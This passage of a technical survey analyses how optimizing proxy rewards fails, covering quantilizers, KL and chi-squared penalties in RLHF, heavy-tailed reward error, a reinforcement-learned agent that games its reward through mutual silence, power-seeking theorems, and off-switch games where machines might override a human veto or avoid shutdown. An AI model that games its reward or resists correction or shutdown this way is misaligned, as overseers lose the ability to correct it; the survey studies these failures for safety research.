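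He writes the true value as *U* + *I*, where *U* is the proxy score and *I* is the hidden value that the proxy leaves out. The only thing the designers know about *I* is that it averages at least −*k* over the demonstrations, which serve as the base policy. If *I* is never positive, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least

E_Q[*U*] − *k*/*q*.

With *k* = 0.1, reducing *q* from 10 per cent to 1 per cent increases the deduction from 1 to 10. This improves the guarantee only if it raises the average proxy score by more than 9. If the proxy scores are nearly equal, imitation has the best guarantee even at this value of *k*.

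If hidden value can reach some positive amount *c*, the guarantee falls by a further *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*, which is 99 when *q* = 1 per cent and *c* = 1. This happens because demonstrations with positive hidden value can offset very harmful ones in the average. If 99 per cent of the demonstrations have a hidden value of +1 and the average is −0.1, the remaining 1 per cent average −109. If the proxy ranks that 1 per cent highest, the quantilizer will choose only from them.

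In two other cases, quantilizing doesn't give the best guarantee. When losses have a limit but gains don't, Carey proves that the best guarantee comes from either maximizing or imitating. Suppose *k* = 1, the demonstrations average 5 on the proxy, the best option scores 20, and hidden value is never below −10. Maximizing guarantees 10 and imitating guarantees 4. If hidden value could be as low as −18, maximizing would guarantee only 2, so imitating would be better. When hidden value has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

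An agent with wide-ranging effects on the world is probably closest to this last case, because its actions may have large unforeseen consequences of both kinds. Quantilizing suits narrower tasks, where designers can argue that the proxy rarely underrates a plan by much and that a modest improvement on human performance is enough.

### The KL penalty

Developers of language models usually set a softer limit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they adjust a model to earn a high score from a reward model and charge it for moving away from the model they started with. The charge is proportional to the KL divergence of the new policy π from the base policy π₀,

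KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(*x*) ln(π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)),

where *x* ranges over possible outputs. Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

E_π[*U*] − β KL(π‖π₀).

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another must leave this total unchanged. That requires *U*(*x*) − β ln(π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)) to be the same for every output, which gives

π(*x*) = π₀(*x*) e^(*U*(*x*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The penalty therefore multiplies each output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

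The result is sensitive to β. If the bad plan in the 10,000-plan example has a proxy score of 1 and all the others have 0, the optimal policy picks the bad plan about 0.03 per cent of the time with β = 1, 1.5 per cent with β = 0.2, and 69 per cent with β = 0.1.

A quantilizer has a small KL divergence, at most ln(1/*q*), which is 4.6 nats for *q* = 1 per cent. But a policy with a small KL divergence isn't necessarily a quantilizer. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the factor by which each output's probability changes, weighted by how often the *new* policy produces that output. An output that stays rare can therefore become thousands of times as likely while adding very little to the divergence.

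### Heavy-tailed error

Consider an output that earns a proxy reward of 10,000 and that the base policy produces with probability 10⁻⁶. Raising its probability to 10⁻³ adds about 10 to the average reward. The divergence is

10⁻³ × ln(1,000) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.0069 − 0.0010 = 0.0059 nats.

If the reward of 10,000 was an error, the policy has gained 10 points of proxy reward and no true value.

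Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso generalize this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value and *X* is the error. Suppose the base policy exceeds a reward of *t* with probability *F*(*t*), and a new policy raises this probability to *c*/*t*. The average reward then rises by about *c* or more, while the divergence from the base policy is at most roughly (*c*/*t*) ln(1/*F*(*t*)). If *F*(*t*) falls like 1/*t*², the logarithm grows slowly and the divergence shrinks towards zero as *t* increases. For a gain of 10, the divergence is about 0.01 nats at *t* = 10,000 and 0.00015 nats at *t* = 1,000,000. If *F*(*t*) instead falls like e^(−*t*), the logarithm grows as fast as *t* and the divergence approaches 10 nats.

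So with heavy-tailed error, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small divergence from the base policy. If true value is light-tailed, meaning that very large values are exponentially rare, a policy this close to the base policy can't achieve much more true value. The result also applies to language models because a model builds its text one piece at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text, so a model can in principle produce any distribution over texts. "Catastrophic" in the title means that optimization leaves true value where it began, not that it lowers it.

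Light-tailed error that is independent of true value leads to the opposite conclusion. Let true value *V* and error *X* both be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Since e^((*V*+*X*)/β) splits into one factor for *V* and another for *X*, the penalty's solution shifts the mean of each by 1/β. At β = 1, the average true value is 1 and the divergence is 1 nat. At β = 0.5, the average true value is 2 and the divergence is 4 nats. Weakening the penalty always raises the average true value in this example. Kwa and his co-authors prove that true value grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that the base policy has no upper limit on true value.

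Replacing the KL penalty with a hard threshold gives much the same result, so it doesn't remove the problem. The paper considers an agent that picks at random among options with a proxy score above *t*, which describes a satisficer or, with a suitable threshold, a quantilizer. As *t* rises, true value returns to the base policy's average if the error is independent and its tail is heavy enough, but grows without limit if the tail is light enough.

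The theorem for heavy tails proves only that worthless policies exist. Training may instead find policies that earn high rewards at a higher divergence and also have more true value. But Kwa and his co-authors expect little true value if developers hold the divergence to a fixed target, as some RLHF systems do. Once the average proxy reward is large, a policy gains much more reward by making its rare exploits more severe than by keeping its ordinary responses good.

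Whether these results matter in practice depends on how real reward models behave. The team tested one based on Pythia, with 1.4 billion parameters, and a larger one called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the units of text that language models read) with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring sequences found none that a policy could exploit with only a small KL divergence. Using the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would require 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026.

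This is good evidence that ordinary sampling from these two models doesn't produce heavy-tailed rewards, but weaker evidence about outputs that sampling and this search never reached, since there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A finite set of texts has a maximum reward, so its reward distribution can't strictly be heavy-tailed. The practical concern is that the distribution could look heavy-tailed up to very large values. Bounding the reward would rule this out, but it can introduce a new error when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent whose reward is clipped at a large loss would have no incentive to prefer that loss to a much larger one.

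The favorable result depends on the error being independent of the true value, which is its less secure assumption. In one of the paper's counterexamples, *V* has a standard normal distribution, and the error is normal with variance 4 when *V* lies between −1 and 1 but zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of true value and has light tails. But the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from options with a true value between −1 and 1, because only their scores can be raised by error. Selection then favors mediocre options with large positive errors, and the true value stops growing. According to the paper, dependence between error and true value is the likely reason experiments have found overoptimization with reward models that appear light-tailed.

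### Charging for the square of the change

Designers could choose a penalty that costs more for making rare outputs common. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *Q*(*x*) (*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) − 1)².

Its penalty depends on the square of the change in probability, while KL divergence depends on the logarithm. For example, one change to a policy might raise an output's probability from 50 to 60 per cent, and another might make the shift from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ described above.

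| Change in probability | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent to 60 per cent | 0.020 nats | 0.04 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ | 0.006 nats | 1.0 |

The suspicious shift incurs less than a third of the ordinary shift's KL penalty but 25 times its chi-squared penalty.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a guarantee. For any quantity *f* with a finite variance under the base policy,

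E_P[*f*] − E_Q[*f*] ≤ √(χ²(*P*‖*Q*) × Var_Q(*f*)).

In the example, the reward has a variance of about 100 under the base policy and the divergence is about 1, so the average can rise by at most about 10, and it rises by that much. The same inequality applies to unmeasured harm, so a small chi-squared divergence keeps the expected harm close to the base policy's, as long as the harm has a finite variance.

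Some heavy-tailed quantities have infinite variance, and for those the inequality gives no useful bound. The penalty for making a rare output common is also just as large when that output is excellent. Like the quantilizer's bound, the penalty protects against unknown errors by giving up most of the benefit of unusual discoveries.

### When the base policy is a learned imitation

The guarantees so far are stated in terms of how far an AI's policy departs from one that its designers trust. Developers of language models don't have such a trusted policy in a form they can compute. They have a model trained to predict what people write, and they hope that a policy close to this model will also be close to what people would do.

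*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why limiting an agent's KL divergence from an imitator of trusted people can fail. Suppose the people never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 per cent because it hasn't seen enough data to rule the action out. The people's KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitator counts as accurate. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because the agent sometimes takes the action they never take.

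A reward-seeking agent can enlarge such gaps. The paper studies an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computer program that might be generating the demonstrations and favours short ones. One candidate program behaves like a careful person. Another behaves identically until some event that has never happened, such as the arrival of a new kind of message, and from then on pursues the highest possible reward. The second program is longer by the code needed to recognize the event and search for good plans. Past observations provide no evidence against it, because the two programs have made the same predictions so far.

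If the extra code takes 50 bits, the imitator must keep giving the second program at least 2⁻⁵⁰ times as much weight as the first. Once the event occurs, an agent can therefore switch to behavior that earns near-maximal reward while diverging from the imitator by at most 50 bits, or about 35 nats, in total over the rest of its life. That is a large divergence for a single action, but a small one per action if the agent can spread it over thousands of them. The bound doesn't depend on how safely the demonstrators behave.

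More training data helps very little. As the data grows, more of the simple events have already happened, so an agent must wait for a more complicated new event, which takes more code to recognize. But the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The paper compares this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

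To test whether something similar happens in a real model, the team trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model, played the student and served as the teacher's base policy. The teacher earned a reward for each student reply, based on how positive a separate sentiment model judged it. The team capped the teacher's total divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

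The agent, acting as teacher, learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and many empty replies fit into one conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent could establish the mutual silence early and maintain it using almost no more of its budget. With 10 nats it did this less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the untrained model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89 per cent of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85 per cent.

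The silences occurred even under a cap of 10 nats. By the paper's rough calculation, real transcripts could justify that figure only if about one teacher in 22,000 (e¹⁰) went silent like this, which the researchers find implausible. Their explanation is that a predictor cannot easily rule out simple behaviour in unfamiliar situations, even behaviour that no person would show. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the silences were at least as frequent, although the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence, not the divergence per token.

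The experiment supports one part of the theory, that an agent can shift an imitator into a simple pattern with little KL divergence. It doesn't show a model waiting for an unprecedented event, and silence is a much simpler strategy than seizing control of a reward. The theorem also concerns an ideal predictor that no one can run. Limiting total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event, would be worse than limiting KL divergence. Cohen's team proves that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the proxy, even if the base policy is the trusted policy itself.

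### Pessimism with requests for help

In 2022, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proposed a repair, an imitator that leaves out any behaviour it isn't sure about. It keeps the most plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model assigns 0.7 to pouring and 0.3 to stopping, and another assigns 0.5 to each, the imitator pours with probability 0.5 and stops with probability 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks a person for help.

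If the imitator keeps the true model of the demonstrator among its models, it never overstates the probability of an action. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting the first also limits the second. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the demonstrator would never take, so a policy with a finite limit on its divergence from the imitator can't take that action either. In theory, the imitator needs less help over time, because the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite.

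An earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), applies the same caution to planning. Its agent has many models of the world, ranked by how well they fit its experience. An agent that is 95 per cent pessimistic takes models in order, starting with the most probable, until they cover just over 95 per cent of its belief. It then chooses the plan whose worst expected reward under any of these models is highest. If a mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every plan might earn nothing, the agent lets the mentor act.

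The design's main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Let μ be the true model of the world, and let *E* be a disaster that nobody has described to the agent. Another model, μ_E, agrees with μ until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Experience can't tell the two apart before *E* happens, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps μ_E among its models. In the worst case, then, causing *E* earns nothing. The agent prefers any plan with a positive worst case, and if there is none it defers to the mentor. The probability that the agent itself ever causes *E* for the first time is at most

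(1 − β)/(*c*_E *w*(μ)),

where β is now the degree of pessimism, *w*(μ) is the agent's initial belief in the true model, and *c*_E is how probable μ_E was relative to μ. If *w*(μ) is 1 per cent and *c*_E is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires 1 − β to be one in ten million.

Both arguments depend on hypotheses that data cannot refute. The Bayesian imitator has to allow for a demonstrator who behaves badly after some new event. An agent can exploit this, so considering more such hypotheses makes the system less safe. The pessimistic planner has to allow for a world that turns bad after some new event, but this restrains the planner, so it becomes safer as it considers more such hypotheses.

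A pessimistic agent can do more than copy its mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that it asks for help ever more rarely. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin, with a reward of 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time.

But the theorem applies to good novelties as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave both to the mentor. The guarantee also doesn't cover a harmful event that has already occurred. If the mentor floods the workshop once, the theorem no longer rules out the agent flooding it again. The performance results hold only in the long run, with no bound on how long that takes. Nobody can compute either design except in very simple settings. Cohen's team suggests approximating the cautious imitator with several separately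 trained models, but is reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all fail to account for the same possibility.

### Stopping when the proxy's gains slow down

Designers can also stop training early without changing the training method. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a geometric picture of an agent's behaviour to derive a rule for when to stop.

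An agent's behaviour can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces. The agent's expected reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates, and the weights define the direction in which reward rises fastest. Training on a proxy reward moves the point from inside the solid straight in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face. The point then moves along the surface, and each new face turns it further from the proxy's direction.

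Let θ be the angle between the proxy's direction and that of the true reward. While training moves in the proxy's direction, the true reward rises as long as θ is less than 90 degrees. Once training slides along a face at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the true reward might fall if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos φ < sin θ. Designers can observe cos φ because it is the proxy reward gained per unit of movement, as a share of the highest possible rate. So the rule is to stop training as soon as cos φ falls below sin θ.

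If the designers know that θ is at most 30 degrees, they stop when the rate drops below half its maximum. If they know it is at most 10 degrees, they can continue until the rate drops below 17 per cent of the maximum. In this setting a better proxy allows a longer search, so work on the specification directly reduces what the designers lose by limiting the search.

The team tested the rule on small simulated problems, including grid mazes and decision trees, with pairs of true and proxy rewards at varying angles. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented this every time. But it has to stop early enough to prevent a fall in any true reward within the angle, and most of those rewards would have kept rising. On average, early stopping lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the problem. The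 loss was smaller when θ was small.

The guarantee depends on θ being at least as large as the true angle. If the true angle is larger, stopping early may do no better than full optimization in the worst case. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements or from what developers know about how the reward was learned. Estimating the frequencies themselves takes a lot of resources when a system has many states.

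### Limited search and power-seeking

Other theorems concern which options an agent tends to prefer when nobody knows its objective. According to Cohen and colleagues, Alex Turner and others defined power in 2021 as the ability to accomplish a randomly sampled goal, and found that reward-maximizing policies tend to seek it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extended the result from maximizing to satisficing and other decision rules that designers can redirect by changing the objective.

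Counting outcomes shows why. Suppose that an agent can reach ten outcomes, one of which requires it to let its operators switch it off, while the other nine require it to stay on. Shuffling ten different scores among the outcomes produces many different objectives. A maximizer stays on under nine-tenths of them, because the highest score falls on one of the nine outcomes that often. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that pass its threshold, which in this example are the three highest-scoring ones. Under seven-tenths of the objectives, being switched off doesn't pass, so the satisficer always stays on. Under the rest, it stays on two times out of three. Overall, it also stays on nine-tenths of the time.

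Lowering the threshold doesn't change this average. A lower threshold lets the agent accept a lower score, but most ways to reach an acceptable score still involve staying on. However, the result counts objectives, and designers don't choose theirs at random. They might deliberately give a high score to being switched off. The count also doesn't give the probability that a particular trained system will resist shutdown.

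The symmetry also disappears if the agent starts from a base policy that treats the outcomes differently. If trusted operators would disobey a shutdown instruction once in a thousand cases, a quantilizer that ranks whole plans with *q* = 10 per cent disobeys at most once in a hundred. A satisficer that picks uniformly among acceptable plans has no such protection, because its rule doesn't take into account which of those plans a trusted person would choose.

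## Theorems about improving the objective

If a proxy is accurate enough everywhere, designers don't need to limit the search at all. Let *T*(*x*) be the true value of a policy *x* and *P*(*x*) its proxy score, and suppose that the two differ by at most ε for every policy available to the agent. Let *a* be the policy with the highest true value and *b* the one with the highest proxy score. Then:

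- *T*(*b*) ≥ *P*(*b*) − ε, because the proxy overrates *b* by at most ε.
- *P*(*b*) ≥ *P*(*a*), because *b* has the highest proxy score.
- *P*(*a*) ≥ *T*(*a*) − ε, because the proxy underrates *a* by at most ε.

Together these give *T*(*b*) ≥ *T*(*a*) − 2ε. If scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, a maximizer loses at most 0.1 compared with the best available policy. The bound has no term for the strength of the search, so it holds under any amount of optimization pressure.

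The condition is hard to meet because it applies to every policy. In the 10,000-plan example, suppose the proxy gives the bad plan a score of 1 and correctly gives each of the others 0. The average error is about 0.1, but the largest is 1,001, and the bound depends on the largest.

Tests measure the error only on the cases they include. In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes an AI that learns its reward from pictures in which smiling people have "happy" written across them and the others have "sad". One reward that fits the pictures depends on the smile, and another depends on the word. The two agree on every training picture, so more pictures of the same kind could not distinguish them. Once the AI can change the text, it can write "happy" across an unsmiling face. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two rewards then differ by 1, and the bound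 permits a total loss. Optimization tends to produce such cases because, as Karwowski and colleagues note, optimizing against a learned reward shifts the distribution of situations away from that of the training data.

### How little disagreement a catastrophe needs

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) calculate how strict a test must be to exclude every disastrous proxy. They define an optimizer as a rule that takes an objective, a starting distribution over states of the world and a level of power *k*, and returns a new distribution. At *k* = 0 the distribution stays the same. As *k* rises, the expected score never falls, and the probability of scoring within any given distance of the maximum, however small, approaches 1. The exponential formula for the KL penalty's optimal policy is one such optimizer, with *k* = 1/β, so weakening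 the penalty amounts to raising *k*.

Here, a proxy is "catastrophic" if unlimited power drives the expected true value to its lowest possible level for every optimizer and every starting distribution that gives each state nonzero probability.

Their simplest theorem concerns a world with *N* states, which people value on a scale from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best. Training guarantees that the agent's values differ from people's in at most a certain share of the states. If people value some states more than others but consider none of them perfect, a catastrophic proxy can satisfy this guarantee whenever the permitted share is at least 1/*N*. The proof uses a proxy that gives a score of 1 to the state people value least and scores every other state correctly. Since 1/*N* is a single state, only a guarantee of complete agreement rules out every catastrophic proxy.

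Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. The trains collide if both turn.

| State | Human value | Catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

If the four states start out equally likely, the exponential rule above causes a crash 25 per cent of the time at *k* = 0, 70 per cent at *k* = 10 and 99 per cent at *k* = 50. A junction with 20 switches would have about a million states, so the permitted disagreement would have to be less than one in a million.

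The test can be looser if people consider many states perfect. A catastrophic proxy must then misjudge all of those states as well as the bad one, since otherwise an optimizer could settle on a perfect state. With 10,000 states, 500 of them perfect, it has to be wrong about at least 501. (This version of the theorem requires people to assign at least three different values.)

Cross and colleagues prove a further theorem that relates directly to the 2ε bound. They describe a world by continuous quantities, such as the positions of atoms, and let the proxy differ from human values by more than a set tolerance only with some small probability. If the proxy never differed by more than the tolerance, a maximizer would lose at most twice the tolerance. But if larger differences have any positive probability, however small, some proxy meets the condition and is still catastrophic to maximize. This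 proxy resembles human values except for a thin spike at the worst state.

Listing everything people care about doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose people value a state at 2*a* + *b* and the proxy scores it at *a* + 2*b*, where *a* and *b* must share a budget of 10. The proxy includes everything people value, unlike the objectives in Russell's argument about neglected variables. Yet an agent maximizing it puts the whole budget into *b*, which people value at 10, when putting it all into *a* would have given them 20. In general, an agent whose proxy increases with every attribute people care about will reach a state where no attribute can improve without another getting worse, and any such state can result from some proxy of this kind. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may sacrifice satisfaction entirely.

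These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one, as Cross and colleagues point out. Cross and colleagues describe the spiked proxy as not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people. Calculating the danger would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training can produce. One candidate is a distribution that favors simple functions, but the result would depend heavily on the language used to measure simplicity.

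The result also depends on optimization power growing without limit. Suppose a careful signaller causes a crash once in a million decisions and otherwise sends both trains straight. If the exponential rule starts from this behaviour, the chance of a crash doesn't reach 50 per cent until *k* is about 138. A quantilizer that draws on the same signaller with *q* = 10 per cent has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a crash at each decision, whatever the proxy. Cross and colleagues themselves suggest designs such as quantilizers, partly because people may find these designs easier to redirect after discovering an error.

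### Letting a person veto a plan

Designers can also build in their uncertainty about the true objective by giving the agent several candidates, each with a probability. The agent then treats human behaviour as evidence about which is right. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others modelled this as a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A person and a machine share the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to infer it from what the person does, so the person has a reason to act in ways that are easy to learn from.

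In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a smaller game of the same kind to study whether such a machine would let people switch it off. The machine can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off. Suppose the machine thinks the plan has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 5 to the person and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −10.

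| Machine's choice | If the plan is good (80%) | If the plan is bad (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 5 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 5 | 0 | 4 |

Waiting is worth 2 more than acting, because the person will stop the plan in exactly the cases where it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine never loses by waiting for a rational person to decide, and that it strictly gains whenever it is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

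Waiting helps the machine only if the person's decision is linked to the plan's value. If a coin toss decided whether the machine could proceed, waiting would be worth 1, compared with 2 for acting at once. A machine that thinks its operators interrupt it at random therefore has no reason to leave the switch alone.

The gain also shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. With a 99 per cent chance that the plan is good, acting is worth 4.85 and waiting 4.95. Asking is worthwhile only if this difference of 0.1 exceeds the value of the human attention it uses. If each question uses attention worth 0.05 on the same scale, the machine still asks, but it stops once the chance of harm falls below 0.5 per cent. A machine with very broad uncertainty would ask all the time, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that it would then be too inefficient to be useful.

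### People who make mistakes

Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. For the machine that is 80 per cent confident, waiting is then worth 4(1 − *e*) − 2*e*, or 4 − 6*e*, which is better than acting only if *e* is less than a third. For the machine that is 99 per cent confident, *e* must be below about 2 per cent. The more confident the machine is in its plan, the more reliable the person must be for waiting to be worthwhile.

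A machine is sometimes right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. They model a person who makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, and again find that the machine defers when it is uncertain and the person is fairly reliable. If the machine is certain of what the person wants, it defers only to someone who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), in which the person first communicates a preference, similarly finds that when the person is imperfectly rational, uncertainty is necessary, though not necessarily sufficient, for the machine not to disable its off switch.

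The machine also needs a model of human error to interpret a veto. If it assumes that people err 10 per cent of the time, a veto lowers its confidence in the plan from 80 to 31 per cent, and it accepts the decision. If it assumes that people err 40 per cent of the time, it remains 73 per cent confident and the plan still has a positive expected value of 0.9, so it prefers to override the veto.

Learning the right error rate from behaviour is hard, because the same behaviour can fit different preferences. Someone who loses a chess game may have tried to win and played badly, or may have lost on purpose. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that nobody can deduce an irrational agent's preferences from its behaviour alone. Designers have to supply assumptions about how people make mistakes, and an error in those assumptions affects both what the machine learns and when it defers.

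Even a perfectly rational person may veto a good plan for lack of information. If the machine has tested an unlabelled liquid and found that it is water, while the person suspects acid, the machine may do better by pouring without asking. Garber and colleagues study such cases in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). They show that giving the person more information can make the machine less willing to defer, a result Nayebi recounts in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). This can happen because the person can infer something about what the machine has seen from what it proposes.

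### When the machine's beliefs are wrong

The off-switch theorem assumes that the machine's beliefs about the person's reward are sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programmer makes a mistake. In its example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. But there is a 10 per cent chance that the programmer has flipped a sign, in which case the machine calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

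The faulty machine is still uncertain about θ and still gets information about it from the person's advice. But the risky action now looks better to the machine than the safe one under either value of θ, so the advice doesn't change its choice. In 5 per cent of games the sign error coincides with θ = 1 and the person loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The person can't gain more than 2 in any game, so the average is negative whatever advice they give.

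Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty machine assigns a higher expected value to continuing than to stopping. Hard-coding obedience does help, because the person can then ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine starts on the risky one. This strategy yields 1 with a correct machine and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But it fails if the machine can find a way to avoid the shutdown instruction.

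Carey tries compensating the machine for being off. A large reward for shutting down leads even a correct machine to shut down and do nothing useful. A reward equal to the machine's expected reward from continuing works if avoiding the shutdown instruction slightly reduces its reward, but fails if avoiding it brings even a slight benefit, such as spare parts from the shutdown mechanism.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether it is a feature or a bug that CIRL agents treat a shutdown order as evidence. It is a feature as long as the agent's hypotheses include the mistake the order is meant to correct. The hypotheses of Carey's machine don't include a flipped sign, and a shutdown button exists mainly for mistakes nobody anticipated. To be safe in this way, a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and Carey considers exact reasoning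 over so many possibilities intractable.

### Fully updated deference

A machine that learns from people will also run out of things to learn from them. Suppose the machine in the off-switch game starts with odds of 4 to 1 that its plan is good and makes five observations, each four times as likely if the plan is good as if it is bad. The odds rise to 4,096 to 1, and the gain from waiting falls from 2 to 0.0024. If asking a question lowers the payoff by 0.05, the machine will by then have stopped asking. AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference, after an article on the wiki Arbital.

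The machine stops deferring once its observations have made it confident in one of its hypotheses. People lose almost nothing from this if it has learned correctly. But if all its hypotheses were wrong, it has become confident in whichever one fitted best, and its incentive to defer is weakest just when people need to correct it, which is the case a safety measure is meant to cover.

Permanent uncertainty wouldn't solve this, because a machine has reason to defer only if it expects the person's decision to reduce its uncertainty. If it is 60 per cent confident in its plan and believes that nobody, including the person, can find out more, it expects the person's decision to be no better than a coin toss and has no reason to wait.

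The philosopher Sven Neth gives two further reasons for doubt in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). An AI agent might not value learning, and one that does might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. The theorem that free information never lowers expected value applies to agents that maximize expected value and expect to revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Designers would have to make sure that a trained system reasons this way before relying on the theorem.

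Nayebi responds to such failures by making deference a goal in its own right. His agent has five separate objectives: deferring to people, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task. The weights ensure that a gain on the task can never outweigh a failure to defer. The agent waits for approval even if it is sure that its plan is good, so the design avoids the problem of fully updated deference.

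This leaves the designers less to get right, since they need to specify obedience and a few other properties instead of everything people value. But the agent still has to learn those properties from data. Like the 2ε bound, Nayebi's single-step theorem for learned objectives uses the largest error in any possible history. It limits the probability of failure to a multiple of that error. His design also relies on people to use the veto well, and he proves that an obedient agent can still do net harm.

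### Armstrong's case for maximizing expected value

Uncertainty over objectives might prevent extreme behaviour even without a veto. Stuart Armstrong (2019) argues in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* that an AI suffers Goodhart losses because its designers leave their uncertainty out of its objective. If they include all of that uncertainty, the AI can maximize expected value in the ordinary way.

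Armstrong's example is a robot that crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses 1 point for every turn it takes. The designers add a penalty of 100 for running over a baby, and the robot avoids the baby but hits some vases. Armstrong would have the robot treat the baby as one example of the things people value, instead of adding a rule against hitting vases. If the robot estimates that one in six unfamiliar objects is worth 10 points, then a nine-turn route that crushes two objects has an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3. The robot can compare this with longer routes that crush fewer objects.

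People may also underestimate how much they have left out. In Armstrong's example, they say they value one object in twelve, then one in nine, then one in six, correcting themselves after each accident. A robot that notices the trend could infer that the right figure is one in three, and would then risk crushing only one object.

A mixture of objectives can still produce extreme behaviour, and Armstrong defends such behaviour in *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019). Suppose a robot stands between two squares and knows that people value the time it spends on only one of them, but not which one. It assigns a probability of 50.1 per cent to the left square and 49.9 per cent to the right. It goes left and stays there forever, since moving back and forth would waste turns in the middle. Armstrong argues that a supporter of either square would have approved of this seemingly reckless policy before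 knowing which square would turn out to be more probable.

In his view, people object to such behaviour largely because each additional unit of most things is worth less to them than the last. Suppose the robot has 100 hours to divide between the squares, and the value of time on the correct square is the square root of the hours spent there. The best plan is to spend 50.2 hours on the left and 49.8 on the right, which achieves about 71 per cent of the maximum under either hypothesis. The robot is as uncertain as before, but it now divides its time almost evenly because it has been told that returns diminish.

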